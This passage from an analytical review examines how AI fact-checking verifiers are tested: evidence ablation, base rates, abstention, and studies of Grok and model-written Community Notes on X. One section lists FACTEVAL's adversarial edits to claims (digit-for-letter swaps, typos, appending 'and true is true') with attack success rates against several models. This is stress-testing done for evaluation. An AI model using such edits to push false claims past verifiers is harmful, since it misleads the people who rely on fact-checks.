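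The effect of removing overlap after the fact is harder to interpret. In the health benchmark used by Deka and Singh, 588 of 1,752 test items share their exact evidence with items outside the test set. After the researchers removed overlapping items, the average macro-F1 of the trained classifiers fell from 0.547 to 0.529. But the scores of models that were only prompted, and so never trained on the shared evidence, fell further, from 0.394 to 0.356. The removed items were probably easier or had a different mix of labels, so the classifiers' drop does not measure how much the overlap helped them.

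Holding out one group can still change several things at once. If all the medical claims are from 2026 and all the political ones from 2022, the test can't separate the effect of domain from the effect of date. Collecting old and new claims in both domains fixes this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accuracy is 81% on old political claims, 75% on new political claims, 64% on old medical claims and 58% on new medical claims. The later date then lowers accuracy by 6 points in either domain, and moving from political to medical claims lowers it by 17 points in either period.

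### Removing the evidence in rounds

The gold-evidence test cannot show whether a correct verdict depended on the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this dependence. The verifier reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and cites the sentences it used. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds. Once the remaining text no longer settles the claim, the verdict should become "not enough information". In their example, a Llama model correctly confirms that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the researchers delete the sentence that proves this, the model gives the same verdict and cites an unrelated sentence.

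If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ the share of claims that still get their original correct label after round r, the three metrics are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

end-state retention = 1 − a₄ / a₀

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

Higher is better for all three. (The name "end-state retention" is misleading, since a high value means that few of the original verdicts remain.)

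Deng and colleagues also developed a training method called REAL. It uses each claim twice, once with its full document and correct label, and once without the gold evidence and with the label "not enough information". Annotators often mark only some of the sentences that prove a claim, so the researchers used three language models to find others and added to the gold evidence any that at least two models found.

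Llama 3.1 8B was trained on FEVER alone and tested on FEVER and three other datasets. Check-COVID contains claims about the pandemic. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary training on claims with their evidence. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Version of Llama | Accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Original | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
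| FEVER | Fine-tuned | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| FEVER | REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| SciFact | Original | 82.7 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| SciFact | Fine-tuned | 90.0 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 22.8 |
| SciFact | REAL | 89.4 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Climate-FEVER | Original | 69.4 | 37.1 | 72.9 | 70.9 |
| Climate-FEVER | Fine-tuned | 84.5 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 20.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | REAL | 74.9 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
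| Check-COVID | Original | 83.1 | 44.7 | 92.8 | 74.3 |
| Check-COVID | Fine-tuned | 87.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 23.8 |
| Check-COVID | REAL | 88.9 | 92.6 | 100.0 | 97.7 |

The fine-tuned version was 96% accurate on FEVER with the evidence and still about 86% accurate after the first deletion. Deng and colleagues attribute such persistence to memory. But they had excluded claims labelled "not enough information" from the data, so the model saw no examples of that answer during ordinary fine-tuning and may have learned never to give it. FEVER's give-away wording could also have kept the accuracy high.

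The original Llama had no such training, so its results are better evidence of reliance on memory. They are not conclusive, because the test deletes only the sentences that the model cites. Llama cited 69% of the gold sentences on FEVER, so the remaining text sometimes still contained proof.

REAL's near-perfect scores come from a test that closely resembles its training. The results on the other datasets show that abstaining carries over to new subjects, but it can also lower accuracy. On Climate-FEVER, REAL scored almost 10 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Every test claim was either supported or refuted, so abstaining too often would lower the score.

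Ideal offset is the least useful of the metrics because low initial accuracy raises the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 90.7 on FEVER and 94.1 on Climate-FEVER, although its immediate sensitivity was slightly lower on Climate-FEVER. Its initial accuracy there was 49%, compared with 81% on FEVER, so it had fewer correct verdicts to keep.

### Small edits to the claim

Changing a claim's wording while keeping its meaning tests whether the verifier depends on surface form. It is the same idea as randomising the poster, applied to the text. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, made 16 kinds of edit to FEVER claims and left the evidence alone. Ten affect words or phrases:

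- expanding or contracting phrases such as "did not"
- shuffling the word order
- writing numbers as words
- repeating the start of the claim at the end
- breaking subject-verb agreement
- adding a typing error
- repeating a word
- replacing adjectives with synonyms
- adding "and true is true" three times
- spelling words as they sound

The other six swap, repeat, insert or delete characters, replace letters with near-identical symbols, or replace them with digits, as in "M3xican".

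The table shows accuracy for a fine-tuned BERT and three prompted models, Mistral, Gemma and Llama, with seven or eight billion parameters. Only Mistral's prompt included solved examples. For the last two edits, the table shows results for the stronger of two settings.

| Edit | BERT | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 83.8% | 77.4% | 57.4% |
| Numbers as words | 81.6% | 81.8% | 74.7% | 47.2% |
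| Typing error | 75.0% | 78.2% | 72.1% | 44.2% |
| Characters swapped | 71.9% | 74.6% | 70.4% | 39.1% |
| Words shuffled | 73.2% | 59.9% | 65.0% | 35.7% |
| Near-identical symbols | 70.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 47.5% |
| Digits for letters | 48.7% | 43.0% | 50.9% | 37.5% |

Some of these losses probably have little to do with the edits. Writing numbers as words can affect only claims that contain a number, yet BERT's score fell by 12 points after this edit. Its scores after five other light edits were within half a point of that result. Losses this similar suggest a common cause, such as a change in formatting or in the selection of claims.

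Some edits also change a claim's meaning. A character swap turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a claim about 1979. Llama and Gemma switched from "supported" to "refuted", which is correct for the new claim, but the test counted both answers as errors. Shuffling words can also reverse a claim's meaning.

Mamta and Cocarascu also report an attack success rate for each edit. For BERT, this rate equals the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. It can understate how many verdicts changed, because an edit that makes one verdict wrong and corrects another leaves accuracy the same.

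Training BERT on edited claims helped it with some edits but not others. The success rate of digit edits against it fell from 48% to 17%, while the rate for character swaps stayed at about 23.5%. Adding edited examples to Mistral's prompt helped with digit edits and shuffled words but made several lighter edits more harmful.

The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the method is more useful than the numbers. A medical version of the test could replace a drug's brand name with its generic name, or "10 mg" with "ten milligrams". It should also include edits that change whether a claim is true, such as a dose ten times too high, because a verifier that never changes its verdict would pass a test made only of harmless edits.

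### Abstention and confidence after a shift

A verifier can avoid errors by declining to answer, as GPT-4o often did on the multilingual claims. Accuracy on answered claims therefore means little without coverage, the share of claims answered. Suppose verifier A answers 90 of 100 claims and gets 72 right, while verifier B answers 50 and gets 45 right. B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 80%. But if A answered only the 50 claims it was most confident about and got 46 right, it would be the better verifier at equal coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends this kind of matched comparison. Researchers should also record abstentions separately from "not enough information" verdicts, which can be both correct and fully confident.

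Coverage depends partly on the prompt. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools, rewording the instructions raised Claude Sonnet's share of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%.

A developer usually sets a confidence threshold on familiar claims. Suppose that answers with confidence above 0.8 are 90% accurate on political claims but only 75% accurate on medical claims. A higher threshold can correct this if less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that, under this condition, raising the threshold cannot increase the error rate among the remaining answers. If the shift has also changed the ranking, so that the verifier gives its highest confidence scores to its worst mistakes, a higher threshold can increase the error rate. The developer needs labelled medical claims to tell these cases apart.

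The same confidence signal can be useful on one dataset and weak on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and used the results to decide which answers to keep. When 80% of answers were kept, a Qwen model's error rate on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with a score based on the average probability of the answer's words. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and two other models did worse with it.

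Statistical guarantees may not hold after a shift either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applied a confidence correction fitted on one set of questions to another set without refitting it, and notes that no comparable guarantee holds after such a change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested a rule designed to keep the error rate among answered inputs below 10%. Over 27 tests on shifted data with each of two models, the error rate averaged 5.2% and 6.2%, but it exceeded the limit in four tests with one model and six with the other. Because the rule was cautious, it answered only 33% and 60% of inputs. A common alternative answered 54% and 74%, but its error rates were 24.5% and 12.1%, because its guarantee covers all inputs together and not just the ones it answers.

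## Accuracy on the claims people actually ask about

Suppose a verifier is right about 85% of false claims and 85% of true ones. Its accuracy is 85% on any mixture of the two, but how far a person can trust a "false" verdict depends on how many of the claims are false. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is false once the verifier has labelled it so:

P(claim is false | verdict "false") = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)(1 − t))

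Here r is the share of claims that are false, s is the share of false claims the verifier rejects, and t is the share of true claims it accepts. In the AVeriTeC sample that Lu and Setiawan used for entity masking, 68% of the claims were false. At that rate the formula gives 0.578 / 0.626, or 92%. If 10% of the claims are false, it gives 0.085 / 0.220, or 39%. Out of 1,000 such claims, the verifier catches 85 of the 100 false ones and wrongly rejects 135 of the 900 true ones, so most of its "false" verdicts are wrong.

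| Share of claims that are false | "False" verdicts that are correct | "True" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 92% | 73% |
| 49% | 84% | 86% |
| 10% | 39% | 98% |

The mixture also affects which verifier looks better. Suppose a stricter one rejects 95% of false claims but accepts only 75% of true ones. On the AVeriTeC mixture it is 89% accurate, which is better than the first. Where 10% of claims are false, its accuracy drops to 77%, and 70% of its "false" verdicts are wrong. A developer who chooses a verifier by its score on fact-checkers' claims may therefore choose the one that does worse on the claims the public asks about.

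### What people ask Grok to check

Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok typically replies within a minute. The requests and replies are public, so researchers can study both.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) drew a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". They excluded posts that had since disappeared and posts that were replies, which left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. A Claude model sorted Grok's answers. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true.

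Professional fact-checkers rate a much smaller share of claims "true" than Grok does, only 8% in a collection of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations. The collection's total includes partly true claims, whereas the figure for Grok leaves out its mixed answers. Including those answers lowers Grok's share to 41%, which is still five times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from who chooses the claims. One of the organisations, Wisconsin Watch, answers questions from its readers, and 74% of its verdicts are "true".

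Grok's verdicts can be wrong, so the real share of true posts, T, may differ from the share it judged true:

share judged true = t·T + (1 − s)(1 − T)

If Grok rates 51.4% of posts as true and is right about 85% of both true and false posts, then 52% of the posts are true. If it instead accepts 90% of true posts but rejects only 70% of false ones, just 36% are true. Wack and Warren compared a sample of Grok's verdicts with those of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity is correct, 50% to 53% of posts are true, depending on whether one counts requests or posts. But two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes, and the posts that had disappeared may have been false more often than the rest.

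About 90% of the answered requests were about a stated claim, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was genuine. The Claude model classed 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding these raised the share judged true only to 53%.

For most of these posts, Grok's answer was the only check that X offered. Only 3.3% displayed a Community Note when the researchers collected the data, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. About sources, 30% of Grok's answers named one or gave a link, and another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives a user little to verify.

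*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classified 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025. Users asked for verification in 18% of them and for other information in 37%. Most prompts were not in English, 77% of users called on Grok only once, and its replies usually reached small audiences.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of these requests. It covers English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X from February to September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The researchers also asked professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of the posts. The September 2026 version, retitled "Fact-checking using AI", has two more authors and different figures, which Wack and Warren report.

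| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Agreement between fact-checkers | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the February version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than they agreed with one another. In the September version, the gap was only 1.4 points. With 188 posts, the margin of error on each figure is about 7 points, so the September result is compatible with no gap or a moderate one.

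A verifier's rate of disagreement with fact-checkers can overstate its error rate. Suppose there are three possible labels, and each fact-checker picks the right one 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two fact-checkers will then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59% of posts. A verifier that is right 73% of the time will agree with a fact-checker on 58%. These figures nearly match September's, but this hypothetical verifier is wrong on only 27% of posts, even though it disagrees with a fact-checker on 42%. Real disagreements are unlikely to be random, and some posts may have no single right label. Measuring the actual error rate would require the fact-checkers to discuss each disputed post and agree on a verdict.

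The two bots also often disagreed with each other. According to the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply.

The developer version of Grok did better than the public bot in the February study. Its agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from their agreement with each other, although 100 posts are too few to rule out a sizeable gap. The two versions may have had different instructions, and the developer version may have answered later, after more evidence had appeared online. Wack and Warren attribute the September figure to Grok-3 without specifying which version gave the answers, so the smaller gap may not apply to the answers X users saw.

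A public product can also perform better than its developer version. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found errors in Gemini models tested through the developer interface. After it contacted Google, the same claims were "consistently debunked" on the Gemini website. A benchmark that uses the developer interface may therefore test a different verifier from the one the public uses.

In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 US participants, reading a model's fact-check made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

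### The partisan gap in ratings

Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. As with the PolitiFact statements, this difference is not necessarily due to bias.

Suppose that 60% of the Republican posts people ask about are false, compared with 45% of the Democratic ones. A verifier that is right about 85% of true and false posts from either party will label 57% of the Republican posts false and 46.5% of the Democratic ones. The gap in verdicts is 10.5 points, smaller than the real gap of 15:

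gap in verdicts = (s + t − 1) × gap in false posts

Now suppose half of each party's posts are false, and the verifier wrongly rejects 36% of true Republican posts but only 15% of true Democratic ones. The gap in verdicts is again 10.5 points, but this time it is entirely due to the verifier's bias.

Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have produced the same pattern. That makes the first explanation more plausible, though human raters could share a bias with the models. The sample also depends on which posts users chose to ask about. Users of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, and their reasons for doubting a post may vary with its author's party. The fact-checked sample is too small to compare error rates. Even if its 188 posts were split equally among true and false posts from each party, each of the four groups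 would have only 47, and an error rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Three months of model-written Community Notes

X also lets outside developers connect models that write Community Notes. Li and Bakker ran such a system from November 2025 to January 2026 (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system skipped 29% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

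The raters were 42,521 Community Notes contributors, not professional fact-checkers, and they could see which notes a model had written. A rating of "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. After adjusting for differences between notes and between raters, Li and Bakker found that the model's notes scored 0.098 higher among politically neutral raters and 0.095 higher among left-leaning ones. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was only 0.012, probably too small to distinguish from zero, although Li and Bakker describe it as holding across the political spectrum.

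X displayed 13% of the model's notes and 18% of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of this gap. A model can write a note only after enough users have flagged the post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes had an average score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. People who rated both kinds of note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time, favoured the model's 16% of the time and favoured the human's 13% of the time.

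A note rated helpful can still be inaccurate, because raters who usually disagree can agree on a mistake. The study did not have fact-checkers examine the notes. Its closest measure of accuracy is the "incorrect" tag, which raters can add when they call a note unhelpful or only somewhat helpful. They added it to 24.0% of such ratings for the model's notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The model did better on the tags for good sources and unbiased language, so its advantage seems to come from presentation and sourcing rather than from fewer errors.

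The model did worse on the tag "note not needed", which raters chose in 37% of critical ratings of its notes and 26% of critical ratings of human notes. It had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. Few benchmarks would reveal this weakness, because they normally contain only claims that someone has already judged worth checking. The model also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which its tools could not detect.

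Model-written notes are becoming common. A Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight automated accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that the automated share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. Datasets like CommunityFact, which are built from such notes, will increasingly test models against text that other models wrote.

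### Breaking news

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyses the 312 answers Grok gave to 353 user queries about the video. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the answers wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite verdicts within the same minute. In some answers it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it cited captions that were not in the video.

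Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its earliest known appearance, and its answers improved, although it still called the video real in some of them. But notes usually arrive too late to help. In Wack and Warren's study, only 5.7% of the posts that eventually displayed a note had one before the first request to Grok.

Grok may also be reducing the supply of notes. According to Indicator, a working paper by Zhou and Hou found that people wrote, rated and requested fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from the earlier trend. Renault and colleagues observed a similar drop but do not claim that Grok caused it. If it did, users were replacing notes with a faster check that partly depends on them.

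Accurate reporting can mislead a verifier too. When users asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok called it authentic, citing real reports of strikes from CBS News and CNN. Those reports confirmed the strikes but were not evidence that the video showed them. Grok did better with a text claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it could not verify this.

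Similar errors recurred in the war that began in February 2026. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh, describes a video of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza that Grok identified as recent footage from Tehran. Grok also used Factnameh's work. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, which runs Factnameh, counts 560 mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies by the ceasefire on 8 April, in 17 languages. Many concerned genuine footage of a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which some posts falsely attributed to older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. A verifier that treats all dramatic war footage as suspect would also have wrongly doubted this footage. ASL19 examined only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its count shows that Grok can use fact-checks but doesn't measure how often Grok's answers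 were right.

In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) lists further failures, including false information about the Bondi Beach attack, but reads the research as suggesting that Grok is right more often than wrong. Both can be true, because well-known failures come from the moments when fact-checking is hardest and reveal little about how Grok handles the average request.

Chatbots sometimes handle recent news well. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 audit in which six chatbots were asked 2,100 same-day news questions. Many of them exceeded 90% on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. The multiple-choice questions came from published news, so a good source usually existed. People who ask about a new video often have no such source, and their question may contain the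 falsehood that needs checking.

Tests built only from false stories don't measure whether chatbots recognize true ones. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), run with NewsGuard, chatbots did well on 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. The two tests used different claims and tools, so they don't establish that chatbots improved in the months between them. A chatbot that rejected every claim would score perfectly on both tests but would have been wrong about the school in Minab.

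Some errors last long after the first hours. Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current and gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

### Five models, one claim

The verdict a person gets can also depend on which model they ask. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz had five leading models rate 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform. The models could search for evidence and reason before rating each claim on a five-label scale from "true" to "false". All five models rated 997 of the claims, and they did not all give the same label on 63% of those. On 23%, the two most distant labels were at least two steps apart on that scale.

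The headline figure of 63% is a rate of disagreement between models, not an error rate, and it depends heavily on the number of models and labels. If each of five models chose the right label 82% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be right on 37% of claims (0.82⁵). They would disagree on almost all the remaining 63%. Adding a sixth equally good model would raise the rate of disagreement to about 70% without making any verdict worse.

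Disagreement sets a minimum for the models' average error rate. If each claim has one right label, at least one of the five verdicts must be wrong on the 63% of claims where the models differ, so the average error rate is at least 63% / 5, or about 13%. Choosing the label next to the right one counts as an error here. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because all five models can make the same mistake.

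The models disagreed mostly on claims between the extremes of the scale. They were unanimous on about half the claims at either end but only about one in ten in between, where human fact-checkers might well disagree too. Overall agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This measure treats disagreements between nearby labels as smaller than those between distant ones. The models' confidence was a poor warning of disagreement, since they rated it 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of answers, including many on which they disagreed.

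Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough. The claims its users submit may also differ from the ones people ask a general chatbot about.

### What benchmark scores predict

If a benchmark reports recall for each label, anyone can recalculate a verifier's accuracy for a different mixture of claims:

accuracy = r·s + (1 − r)·t

In the masking experiment, Qwen3-14B rejected 84.6% of false claims and accepted 42.1% of true ones from memory, for an overall accuracy of 71% on AVeriTeC. If half the claims were true, as with the posts people ask Grok about, the same rates would give 63% accuracy. If only 10% were false, accuracy would be 46%, worse than random guessing. Readers can't make this adjustment when a benchmark publishes only overall accuracy.

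The correction assumes that the verifier handles each kind of claim as well as before, which may not hold for requests on X. A benchmark claim is usually a complete sentence, but a request may refer to a video, a joke or a post that makes several claims at once. Benchmarks built from Community Notes cover only a small part of what people ask about, because few of the queried posts ever display a note. LiveFact is closer to breaking news because it limits the evidence by date, but a model wrote its claims.

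None of these studies tests the same verifier on both a standard benchmark and a random sample of real requests with reliable labels. Grok-4.3 with search reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 on CommunityFact, and an older Grok agreed with fact-checkers on 58% of queried posts. The model version, the posts and the measure all differ, so the gap does not show how much accuracy falls in public use. The studies also do not show whether the verifier that ranks first on a benchmark does best on real requests.

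Private conversations are the largest gap, because people can ask a chatbot about a claim without leaving a public record. The share of false claims in those conversations could be anywhere between the extremes in the first table. Renault and colleagues' comparisons with fact-checkers also cover only English requests, although most of the Grok prompts that Bobek and colleagues sampled were in other languages.

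Measuring accuracy directly on X would be feasible. If a verifier is wrong about 15% of the time, about 540 true posts and 540 false ones would be enough to estimate each error rate to within 3 points. The posts would have to come from a random sample of requests and be paired with the answers users received. Several fact-checkers would need to agree on two labels for each post, one for what the evidence could support when the user asked and one for what later turned out to be true.
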